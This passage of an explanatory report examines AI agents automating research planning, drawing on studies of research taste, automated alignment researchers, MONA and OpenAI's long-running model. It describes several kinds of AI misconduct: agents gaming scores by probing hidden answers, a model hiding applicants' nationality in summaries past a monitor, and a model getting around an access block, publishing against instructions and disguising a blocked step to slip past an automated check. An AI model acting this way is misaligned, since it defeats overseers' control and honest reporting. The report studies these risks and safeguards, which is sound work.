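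Models also predict better when they can consult earlier experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 experimental records from nine research settings. Knowledge from past experiments in a setting raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings of new experiments by 0.27, and adding such knowledge could help more than switching to another model. A large laboratory's archive of old experiments, including the failures, might therefore be very useful to an AI planner. Rivals with similar models but fewer records would gain less from handing research planning to AI.

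### Choosing among problems

Predicting a score does not help anyone decide which score is worth improving. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure *strategic taste*, which includes choosing a good problem. They distinguish it from *tactical taste*, which covers designing experiments and interpreting results.

The researchers judged a project by how quickly its paper gained citations. They took 200 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and kept 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding and reasoning. They ranked these by citations gained per month over 15 months. A model then saw short descriptions of two projects at a time, without results, and recommended one. The researchers turned its choices into a ranking with the Elo system used in chess, and scored the model by the correlation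 between this ranking and the citation ranking.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when instructed to aim for citations. Mahajan and colleagues concluded that these models did not have superhuman taste, but not that they were worse than people, because no person had attempted the task. They also suspect that citations partly reflect authors' fame and access to computing. Since all 38 projects had led to published papers, the test could not show whether a model recognises a project that will fail.

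*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compares how models and people judge AI-written research proposals. Ten AI safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher confidently preferred one proposal by a wide margin. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the other models were close to chance.

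Claude Opus 5 was one of the models near chance, yet it roughly matched the best human attempts on four of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks. A model can evidently be good at choosing experiments for a given problem without sharing experts' judgement about which projects are worthwhile. Companies that want to automate both levels of planning would need separate evidence for each.

Agreement with the experts may not be the right standard, though, because the experts often disagreed with each other. Before the discussions, Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. The 77% applies only to the clearest cases. Most pairs had no settled human verdict for a model to match, and nobody carried out the projects to see who was right.

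*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI proposals with what researchers went on to do. Six models read the literature up to 2025 in four research areas and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the test matched against papers from 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely proposed the concrete approaches those researchers pursued. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals furthest below the human papers on expected chance of success.

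Models seem able to name a popular direction fairly easily, but they have more trouble turning it into a promising plan in one attempt, so choosing a direction may not be the hard part of planning research. Jaffe and Sherburn's models had an easier job in this respect because they could correct a weak plan after every result. Scoring proposals by whether they match later papers also favors popular ideas, but the reviewers gave their lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, so there was little sign that the models had found good ideas that researchers had missed.

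### Whether training can supply research taste

The rapid gains on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks support, at least for re-planning, Anthropic's suspicion that research taste will improve as other abilities have. Pan and colleagues showed that training can improve such decisions directly. They gave one copy of a small model the direction that had turned out better and had it write out its reasoning. They then trained a second copy to produce the same reasoning without being given the answer. On software tasks not seen in training, the second copy's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. Its advice raised another agent's success rate on 41 tasks from 14.6% to 33.7%.

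The opposing view is that long-term taste needs a kind of feedback that training rarely provides. *reinforcement learning agency and taste* attributes the slow progress to how little control models have over what they explore before they receive feedback. Slow feedback is also a problem. If an experiment takes two hours, a model can learn from twelve results a day on one machine, but a research problem that takes six months yields only two results a year.

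The results from Pan and colleagues give this view some support. The 14 models averaged 62.3% when the decisive evidence was already visible as they chose, but 21.0%, slightly below random guessing, when obtaining it required substantial later work. Giving two of the models more time to reason did not help. Even these slower cases were settled within a single agent's attempt at a task, while most choices of research problem take far longer to settle.

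Their training success does not answer the objection, because it came from software tasks where automatic tests check each finished attempt. Laboratories already have plenty of this kind of feedback for re-planning within a well-measured project, and there the optimists have the better case. For choosing problems, researchers have had to look for substitutes. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, train models on signals from the scientific community and report that this improves their ability to judge and propose high-impact ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) instead uses benchmark results, with 11,488 pairs of ideas whose relative performance is known.

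Benchmark results are objective but cover only problems that people already know how to score. Community signals cover more problems, but if they resemble citations, they may teach a model to recognise what is fashionable. Both come only from projects that people chose to pursue. A laboratory could get some of the missing feedback by also running projects its planners had rejected, but this would use computing power that good planning is supposed to save.

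## Research problems handed whole to AI agents

A model that picks a good next experiment may still manage a project badly, because each decision depends on how the earlier ones turned out. In three tests in 2026, researchers gave AI agents a whole research problem and let them choose, run and interpret their own experiments for days. The agents beat a human baseline in two of the tests. In the third, they wrote two papers that experts rejected.

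### Who decided what

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of *weak-to-strong supervision*, which is how to train a strong AI model when its only teacher is a weaker one. People may face the same problem when they supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In the experiment, a small model judged which of two chat answers was better, making many mistakes, and a larger model had to learn the task from those judgements. The agents looked for a training method that would make the larger model better than its teacher.

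Their score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

gap recovered = (trained model − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the larger model's performance when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the larger model to 70% recovers half the gap.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten alignment failures, which are behaviours that developers do not want, such as deceiving users, agreeing with their mistakes or helping with a disguised harmful request. Each team of five agents worked on one failure in a small open model. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure, and the combined score was zero if any of them did not improve. A method also had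 to pass a check that it had not badly damaged the model's general abilities.

In July, for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and rented chips. One question was whether developers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

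| Decision | Weak teacher (Wen and colleagues) | Ten failures (Chen and colleagues) | Unpublished questions (Kirgis and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Researchers | Researchers | The original authors |
| Score | Researchers: share of the gap recovered | Researchers: several benchmarks and a check on general abilities | No fixed score; agents aimed for the conference's standard and consulted AI reviewers |
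| Successive experiments | Agents, from vague starting directions written by researchers | Agents | Agents |
| Stopping point | No stated rule; agents reached the best result within five days | Researchers: after 48 hours, or when progress levelled off | Researchers set the deadline; agents decided when to drop an idea and when the paper was finished |
| Final verdict | Researchers, using hidden answers and new datasets | Researchers, using a benchmark hidden from the agents and audits by another AI model | The original authors |

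These experiments test whether AI agents can revise their plans over many consecutive results, which is the level of planning that companies have most reason to automate. People chose the problem every time, so the experiments don't show whether AI can make that choice.

### Beating the human baselines

The agents with the weak teacher recovered 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours (about 89 hours each), at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had recovered 23% after seven days on the same problem.

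This is a large difference, but the researchers tuned four methods from earlier papers, whereas the agents could invent their own. The agents also worked longer. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The result shows that a company can buy a long and successful search for the price of a few weeks of a researcher's time, but not that an agent chooses better experiments than a person who has the same number of attempts.

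Chen and colleagues paid a larger comparison group of 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to propose 30 training methods for seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. An agent's work cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher's.

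Chen and colleagues, who did this work in an Anthropic fellowship programme, do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing how it performed. The AI figure is the best of roughly 150 methods, so it partly reflects luck in the scoring. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have had better ideas.

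So the experiment compares a single plan with a search that could change direction after every result. Like the earlier learning-rate search, it illustrates how valuable re-planning is, whether a human or an AI does it. A fair comparison would have let the 28 researchers see their scores and try again.

Wen and colleagues have some evidence that the agents' own re-planning contributed to their success. During development, agents made to follow a fixed workflow, from proposing an idea through a plan and code to a full training run, did worse than agents given no workflow. Agents without a workflow would first run a small experiment to test the assumption behind an idea, and they ran full training only if the assumption held. Wen and colleagues also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The results were much worse, partly because agents used compute on ideas they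 would otherwise have dropped after an early failure. Wen and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons at full scale.

It is less clear how much the agents gained from human direction, though brief suggestions evidently helped a good deal. In the weak-teacher experiment, the researchers suggested a different vague starting point to each agent, such as reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents with these suggestions recovered four times as much of the gap as the human baseline, while agents without them quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered almost three times as much.

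In August, human ideas no longer seemed to help. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from one of the human ideas and 30 without one, and both groups did about equally well. In a smaller test on a single failure, they gave each of a team's five agents a different human idea. The team tried a wider range of methods at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts. The August agents used a newer model and began with a shared survey of the literature, and either could explain the change.

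### From small models to production

Both experiments used small models because these are quick to train. A laboratory needs methods that work on the large models it sells, and the results differ on those models.

Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method had recovered 78% of the gap between the small models, but it improved Sonnet 4 by only half a point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but in the technical report the 97% result comes from a different one, so the best method may still be untested at this scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting the large model's own judgements, which the method needs, was too simple. They also note that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

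A laboratory might be able to let agents revise their research plans while working directly on the large model. Chen and colleagues tried this with an early version of Opus 4.8, before it had received most of Anthropic's alignment training. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best version it trained scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

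This is much more encouraging than the test on Sonnet 4. But the agent optimised for the same audit that produced the 65%, while Anthropic's full training must address many problems besides these ten. Anthropic also says nobody has checked whether such gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### Why the authors rejected the papers

The agents that worked on the unpublished questions were good at engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Kirgis et al. had surveyed 11 colleagues before the experiment, and 9 expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors. The agents dealt with every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that ran them.

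The original authors still gave the paper on personality traits 2 out of 6 and the paper on the accuracy alarm 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, objected that the agent had picked its five traits by hand, with no principled reason. It had also trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mostly by counting typical words, which could make the control over the trait look better than it was. He saw little use for changing the weights, because the main result in effect showed that doing so worked no better than an existing technique.

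In the other project, the agent tried several signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could beat simpler methods. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". He considered the alarm the agent recommended instead a copy of earlier work. The alarm had also lost much of its accuracy on real data.

Most of these faults go back to planning. The agent on the personality project had planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods to compare. It settled on the first method after five hours, once a quick test looked positive, and never tried the other two. The agent on the alarm project considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on tests with small or artificial datasets. It spent the 110 hours left before its original deadline on a paper about why the approaches had failed.

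The agents therefore gave up ideas too early and kept a weak paper too long. Both had started with their most ambitious hypothesis, so each hasty rejection left them with something less interesting. They also used less than half of their $3,000.

Other faults had little to do with planning. Both papers were hard to read and exceeded the page limit the agents had been given. Nguyen's complaint about the sweeping conclusion is partly about logic, but it also concerns planning, since an agent that treats a few failures as settling a question stops investigating it. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the underlying cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others blame an inability to let go of an early belief.

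Several features of the test also limit what can be concluded from the rejections. The instructions required a paper and didn't allow an agent to report that it had found nothing worth publishing. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers to the questions. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. No person attempted either question in six days. The original authors worked for months and used far more computing, so a human researcher's paper might also have been rejected if it had been produced on the agents' schedule.

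A second run on the alarm question makes it less likely that the first run's poor result was due to its particular model or software. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's own coding agent, did find a real dataset to test on. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its preferred one properly. It too ended with a negative result and no original contribution.

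Newer models might do better, as Claude Opus 5.5's results on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks suggest, although those tasks came with a score.

### Whether a reliable score explains the difference

A plausible explanation for the contrast is that agents re-plan well only when they have a reliable score. A difference in general ability cannot be the reason, because the same model, Opus 4.8, did well on the ten alignment failures and poorly on the unpublished questions.

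However, the tasks also differed in how original the work had to be. Chen and colleagues had AI judges rate the novelty of some of the agents' methods. The winning methods for two of the failures scored 39 and 42 out of 100, about the same as the human ideas and roughly the level of an obvious combination of known techniques. A NeurIPS reviewer might have rejected those methods too. When Chen and colleagues repeated the search on these two failures and accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel enough, the ratings rose to 64 and 66. The benchmark scores were as good as before or better, although one of the two new methods did worse in the audits. Agents with a score to optimize can therefore produce more original methods on request, at least by an AI judge's ratings. The agents on the unpublished questions had to convince human experts, and this higher standard may still explain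 part of the contrast.

The agents working on the unpublished questions also got feedback from an AI reviewer. It rejected their drafts in every one of about fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Better information alone would probably not have saved these projects, since the agents made poor use of what they had.

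A rejection is much less useful to an agent than a score, though. When an agent changed a training method for the ten failures, it could see from the new score whether the change had helped. The reviewers of the alarm paper returned a "weak reject" ten times in a row and listed the fatal objections among minor ones, so the agent could not tell whether its revisions were helping. Kirgis and colleagues also can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected anything, because the reviewers never saw a good paper.

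The alarm project also had a measurable goal, which was to separate harmful changes in the data from harmless ones. The agent tested how well its alarm did this, but it also chose the test data, and it chose mostly artificial changes. The alarm scored 0.76 on these and 0.60 on real changes, on a common scale where 0.5 is chance. The project lacked a score outside the agent's control. The two successful experiments had one, because researchers had selected the test data beforehand and hidden the answers.

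### Many attempts instead of good choices

A score also lets an agent succeed without planning especially well. Suppose one method in 50 is good enough, and an agent tries methods at random, relying on the score to recognise a good one. With 150 attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one good method. With 15 attempts the chance is 26%, and with three it is 6%.

As for the ten failures, the agents could try so many methods because each took only about 30 minutes to train. In the worked example, too, when experiments take almost no resources, it matters little if an AI planner wastes most of them. Anthropic similarly suggests, based on the weak-teacher experiment, that a large number of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. The agents also read each other's results and built on them, so they were not just guessing at random. But their success is weak evidence of how they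 would do with only three attempts that each took a month.

Chen and colleagues see this as a particular problem for alignment research. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would need many long runs. They expect progress on such failures could fall behind progress in AI's abilities, where feedback is easier to get.

The best way to isolate the effect of the score would be to give agents the same problem with and without it. Jaffe and Sherburn came closest to this when they hid the scoring method in some of their tasks. Performance dropped, which supports the explanation, but the drop was not statistically significant.

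### When the score is wrong

Agents that re-plan to raise a score will also find its weaknesses. In the weak-teacher experiment, they could submit predictions as often as they liked. Some agents worked out the correct answer to a question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score rose or fell. On the mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tests hard to cheat but had not predicted these tricks. They disqualified the results and recommend testing every method on entirely new data.

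Cheating was rarer in August. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these the agent only resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance. None of the winning methods came from cheating.

An honest agent can also do harm if the score it optimizes misses a side effect. In the August experiment, the winning methods for all ten failures made the models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The methods still passed the check on general abilities because its samples were so small that it could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

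*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a more serious version of this problem. It argues that much alignment research consists of tasks without clear criteria, on which people and agents may overlook the same errors. Even agents that don't intend to deceive could then produce convincing work that is wrong. The two rejected papers were a mild case, because the reviewers had spent months on the same questions and saw the faults at once. A company that gives agents a new problem will usually have nobody who already knows the answer.

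Delegated re-planning looks most promising for a laboratory when people can write a good score first. Wen and colleagues expect writing such scores to become the main limit on alignment research, with people designing evaluations while agents propose and test ideas. Human planners would no longer choose the next experiment, but they would still have a strong influence over the project because the score they write determines what counts as progress. They could also become a bottleneck again, and Chen and colleagues already propose software that would automatically turn examples of a new failure into an evaluation.

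Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much progress at the leading AI companies depends on open-ended research and how much on improving results on well-defined measures. Favaro and Clark think most progress is incremental, which suggests that the measurable part is large. If so, companies could hand over most of their re-planning to agents that still cannot write an acceptable conference paper.

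## Whether an AI that re-plans holds a long-term goal

Agents that plan their own experiments can work for days towards an aim that people gave them. A company that leaves re-planning to such agents may still hold the long-term goal itself, or it may have handed that over too. That depends on whether the goal is kept by a person, in a written brief, in the software that calls the model, or in the model itself.

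### Tests for holding a goal

People can look for a long-term goal in an AI's behaviour without deciding whether the AI really wants anything. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) take a similar approach in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They describe AI agents as having beliefs and desires, but their arguments only require that the agents behave as though they did.

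Three tests can reveal goal-holding, and the failed training run can illustrate them.

- *Persistence* means that the objective outlives the session. The team shuts down its agent on Friday and starts a new one on Monday, and the new one goes on looking for the cause of the jump in the loss.
- *Distant effects* means that the system gives up something now for a larger benefit later. An agent might spend two days building a diagnostic tool when it could have skipped the bad data in an hour. To check why, the team could tell it that the project ends tonight. If it drops the tool, it was probably building it for later use.
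- *Preservation* means that when something blocks the plan, the system changes the plan and keeps the objective. If the spare machines are busy, it finds another way to test for a hardware fault.

Companies want a planner to keep its objective when it has to re-plan around an obstacle such as a busy machine. This persistence becomes dangerous when the obstacle is a person who wants to change the objective. A careful team would therefore also replace the objective halfway through the work and check whether the planner's work shifts to the new one.

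A system can pass all three tests even if the model isn't the part that holds the goal. The team can find out which part does by changing one at a time. If the team rewrites the brief and the work shifts to the new aim, the brief held the goal. If the team keeps the brief but switches to another developer's model and the project changes direction, the old model was supplying some of the aim. The software also matters because it contains the rules for which results to keep and when to stop. A program that keeps whatever lowers the prediction error will steer the project towards lower error, even if the brief's aim is to explain the jump.

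### Four ways to divide the planning

| Arrangement | What passes the tests | Where the goal sits |
|---|---|---|
| A person re-plans, and AI does single tasks | The person | The person |
| AI drafts plans, and a person chooses | The person, although the drafts may weigh distant effects | The person, within the options AI offers |
| AI re-plans within a fixed problem, score and budget | The system as a whole, until the budget runs out | The written brief and the software loop, if the model adds no aim of its own |
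| AI chooses the problems | The system as a whole, from one project to the next | The model, to the extent that the brief leaves the aim open |

When a person re-plans, each AI worker finishes before anyone knows what comes next, so the long-term goal exists only in that person's head or notes. If AI drafts the plans, a draft may recommend the diagnostic tool because it will be useful in a month, but the person can still reject the draft or abandon the project without changing anything in the AI.

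An AI that re-plans within a fixed problem no longer needs a human planner between the start and the deadline. It rereads the brief at every step, gives up quick results when the brief makes later ones more valuable, and works around obstacles. It holds a goal, but people wrote that goal and decided how to score the work, and the project ends when the budget runs out.

When AI chooses the problems, it may still have a brief, but it has to decide more of the aim itself. A model told to "find out why the loss jumped at step 40,000" has been given most of its aim, while one told to "make our training runs more reliable" has to decide whether the jump matters. After a few projects, an AI may have written the current brief. People can still read it, but they can't tell from the text how much of the aim came from the company.

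Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a situation that an agent's written goal doesn't cover. The agent is mining the seabed, out of contact with people, when it meets an unknown and apparently intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They accept that the agent might carry on mining, though they think a person might do the same. In research, a model with a broad brief would constantly meet situations the brief doesn't cover, usually with much less at stake.

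### How short tasks can add up to a long-term goal

The arrangement in which AI re-plans within a fixed brief is the hardest to judge, because the arrangement as a whole can hold a goal for weeks even if nobody trained any part of it on results that far ahead.

1. A file contains the objective and a record of the work so far.
2. The software gives both to a fresh copy of a model and asks for the next step.
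3. The model has learned from text how people plan, so it can recommend steps that pay off only later.
4. The software has the step carried out, adds the result to the record and calls another copy.

Each copy has a short horizon and ends after one answer. On Monday, one copy recommends building the diagnostic tool, and on Thursday another copy uses it. Neither works on the project for more than a few minutes, but the series as a whole can pass all three tests.

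Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an early system of this kind, which they call a *language agent*. In Smallville, a simulated town, each resident has a written life story and a growing file of memories. A language model uses the important memories to plan the resident's next day, then revises the plan as the day unfolds. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election, and by the evening the whole town was discussing his chances. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that a language model alone can't form memories or carry out long-term plans. The program around it makes it a planning agent. Planning a day in Smallville is much easier than planning a month of research, but the example shows that a system can hold a goal because of how its parts are arranged.

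This doesn't yet make the system dangerous. In a discussion published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky doubted that many limited agents could add up to a powerful understanding, unless they were in effect running a program that none of them understood. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that systems go wrong because of specific optimisation pressures. He wanted to build weak agents without such pressures and combine them without adding any.

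A research loop could easily fail the second half of Christiano's plan. If it tries 150 training methods and keeps the one with the highest score, it creates a selection pressure that isn't present in any single copy of the model. When the score is flawed, the loop will tend to select methods that exploit the flaw, even if every copy was only trying to give good advice.

### Training a planner to look one step ahead

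A developer could try to control the pressure that comes from training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a variant of reinforcement learning, or training by rewards. The ordinary kind favours the action with the highest

immediate reward + expected later rewards.

This teaches the AI to set up later rewards, including by tricks that nobody notices. MONA replaces the second term, so that training favours the action with the highest

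immediate reward + overseer's approval,

where the approval is an overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how useful the action will be later. The AI can still learn to follow a long plan, but the foresight comes from the overseer.

Suppose a planner has three options after the jump in the loss. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Reward now | Later reward | Overseer's approval | Total in ordinary training | Total under MONA |
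|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the bad data | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Look for the cause | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Make the tests for later runs easier | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Ordinary training teaches the planner to weaken the tests. Under MONA, it learns to look for the cause instead, as long as the overseer sees no use in weaker tests, even if she doesn't recognise them as a trick.

Something close to this happened in one of the experiments. A language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, which had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its programs scored well on its own tests but badly on better tests it never saw. With MONA, its measured score was lower but its programs were better.

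MONA depends on the overseer not waiting for results. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on each loan from its own summary. The researchers built the data so that knowing the nationality improved the decisions. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, and MONA did not. But when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on a frozen copy of the model's later decision, the model again hid the nationality in its summaries, even though training still optimised only one step ahead.

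This is awkward for anyone training a research planner, because the best evidence for a plan is usually that it worked. Pan and colleagues, for example, trained a small model to reason towards whichever direction had turned out better. Each answer was short, but later events determined which answer was right. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that developers can train long-term goals into a model through long episodes or through short ones designed to produce long-term optimisation. He thinks either method makes a model more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond its training episodes, which could motivate it to deceive its developers. There is no sign that this happened to Pan and colleagues' model, but training a planner only on short questions does not guarantee that it won't happen.

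MONA also reduces performance somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues say that it would hardly ever discover something like AlphaGo's "Move 37", a brilliant move that experts first took for a mistake, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, except perhaps in special cases.

Limiting how far ahead a planner is trained to look may reduce performance most where overseers are bad at predicting which experiments will pay off. Farquhar and colleagues varied this limit for an agent in a grid world. Looking further ahead tended to improve performance but also made cheating more likely. When they made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do well. Laboratories with poor overseers would therefore gain most from training their planners on results. The grid world was tiny, however, and the experiments with language models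 had only two steps, so the loss of performance in a real research project is unknown.

### Whether a written goal stays under human control

Even if a series of short tasks holds a goal, people may be able to control that goal better than one inside a model. The objective is in a file that anyone can read and edit. Each copy of the model starts without private memories, and the project stops when its budget expires unless a person renews it.

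Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the most developed case for the written goal. They compare language agents with an older kind of AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests with keys. In training there were many chests and few keys, and the AI learned to collect keys for their own sake. They argue that a language agent with the written goal of opening chests would stop collecting keys once it had enough, because a language model can tell means from ends. In two illustrative calculations, they lower an estimated 10% risk of catastrophe from losing control of an advanced AI to 1.9% and 0.05%.

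Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give two reasons to doubt that a language model could secretly use an agent to pursue a goal of its own. Nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent. And since its weights don't change while the agent runs, it could pursue a long-term plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

The loan experiment shows a weakness in the second part of this answer, which is that readers can miss a message hidden in text they can read. The monitor saw everything the model wrote but almost never flagged the summaries that conveyed the nationality. The model had learned to hide the nationality in its summaries because training rewarded it, so the result doesn't mean that every language agent will hide plans in its notes. But training a planner on the outcomes of whole projects could create a similar incentive.

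A commenter on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper pointed out that Christiano had worried about attacks on the underlying model in a related scheme, and that his proposed defences had significant drawbacks. A laboratory that has several other models check every note for hidden messages loses some of the speed it hoped to gain by automating planning.

Anyone with access to the file can also change an editable goal. Yum, a critic, sees a general conflict between making AI do what its users want and preventing misuse, and Kirk-Giannini shares many of these concerns in a reply to Yum. In a research loop, the agent itself may have access to the file. If it can write to the brief as well as the record, a summary it writes on Friday can become Monday's objective without anyone noticing. Keeping the brief in a separate file that only people can change would be a simple precaution.

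Fresh copies of a model are less independent than they seem, because they share the same training. If that training made the model prefer large experiments, every copy will prefer them, and the project will drift toward larger experiments even if no copy remembers the previous one.

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes how copies that look only at their own reward could still act for each other's benefit. Each copy can press a button that gives it 1 point and takes 10 from the next copy. If all of them press, every copy after the first ends up with −9. If none do, each gets 0. A copy that expects the others to reason as it does will therefore leave the button alone, giving up a point now for the sake of the series. The same can happen if a copy doesn't know its place in the series. Suppose pressing takes 10 points from every copy after the thousandth. A copy that thinks it has more than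 a 10% chance of being one of those won't press.

Starting each step with a fresh copy of the same model produces many near-identical reasoners, none of which remembers its place in the sequence. These are thought experiments about very calculating agents, though, and a commenter on the page expects that ordinary training, which rewards single actions, would discourage cooperation among the copies. He is less confident about training that selects whole policies, which a company would be doing if it ran ten planning systems for a month and kept the most successful. Alternating between models from two developers would make coordination harder, but the company would then have to use its second-best planner half the time.

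Expiring budgets have a clearer effect, since a project stops when its money runs out, whatever goal it was serving. How much control they give depends on how long each budget lasts. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. By that standard, a person who gives an agent a five-day budget should be able to judge five days of its work at once.

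A budget also limits only what the planner does, not what it learned in training. If training rewarded planners for projects that ran through several budgets, a planner could learn to write progress reports that win it the next budget.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model the company designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring.

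Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the new model often looked for ways around it. In one case it spent about an hour getting past a block on outside access, then published a result despite an instruction to share it only inside the company. In another it disguised a step that an automated check had blocked, so the check no longer recognised it.

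The model kept the same objective while changing its plan at each obstacle, which is a clear case of preserving a goal. The evidence that it considered distant effects is weaker, since OpenAI gives no example in which it gave something up for a benefit days later.

In the publishing case, the model took its objective from the rules of the public benchmark it was working on. The rules asked people to publish their results, and the model followed them instead of OpenAI's instruction. Its behavior, as OpenAI describes it, can be explained without a secret aim. This counts against the most alarming version of the claim that re-planning hands over the goal, but it also weakens the reply about written briefs, because an agent reads many texts besides its brief and any of them may contain instructions.

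A brief can also lose its influence on an agent even if the file doesn't change. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. This may affect limits more than objectives, because an agent returns to its objective with every attempt, while a rule against publishing matters only at the end. Fresh copies of the model that reread the brief at each step might avoid some of the forgetting, but OpenAI instead trained the model to remember better. On the persistence test, that training made the model better at holding the goals people give it.

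The case also bears on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's assurances about hidden plans. When the model disguised the blocked step, it wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was avoiding the check, so the readable record revealed the plan to anyone who read it in time. But their other assurance, that the model doesn't know it is driving an agent, can't apply to a model that comments to its user on its own actions.

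OpenAI paused internal use because of incidents like these, which its pre-deployment tests had missed. Its controls had also checked actions one at a time, so a series of steps that each seemed acceptable could lead to a result nobody would have approved. The company made four changes before restoring access.

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions on long runs and to take fewer unwanted actions without permission.
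- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a session, and can pause it and alert the user.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done and more control over it.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though it gives no numbers, and that the ones they missed were low in severity. In one missed case, the model had started looking around other machines for no good reason. The replays could not reproduce every incident exactly, and OpenAI judged the severity itself. OpenAI restored access only inside the company and on a limited scale. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had not seen the model get around the safeguards in any serious way.

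These terms leave the re-planning with the model. OpenAI kept the long runs and brings a person in when the monitor flags something suspicious, though it could have split the work into shorter tasks and had a person decide what to do after each one. If the alarm is false, the user can let the model continue. OpenAI describes the first version of the safeguards as deliberately conservative, and has since been adjusting them to interrupt less often without making them weaker. A paused run waits until somebody looks at it, so the company has much the same reason to reduce these interruptions as it has to automate human re-planning.

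## How human direction could become a formality

People could formally direct research for years and still have little influence on what AI agents do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how something similar could happen to whole societies, and much of its argument also applies to a company whose researchers stop planning.

### Why institutions respond to people

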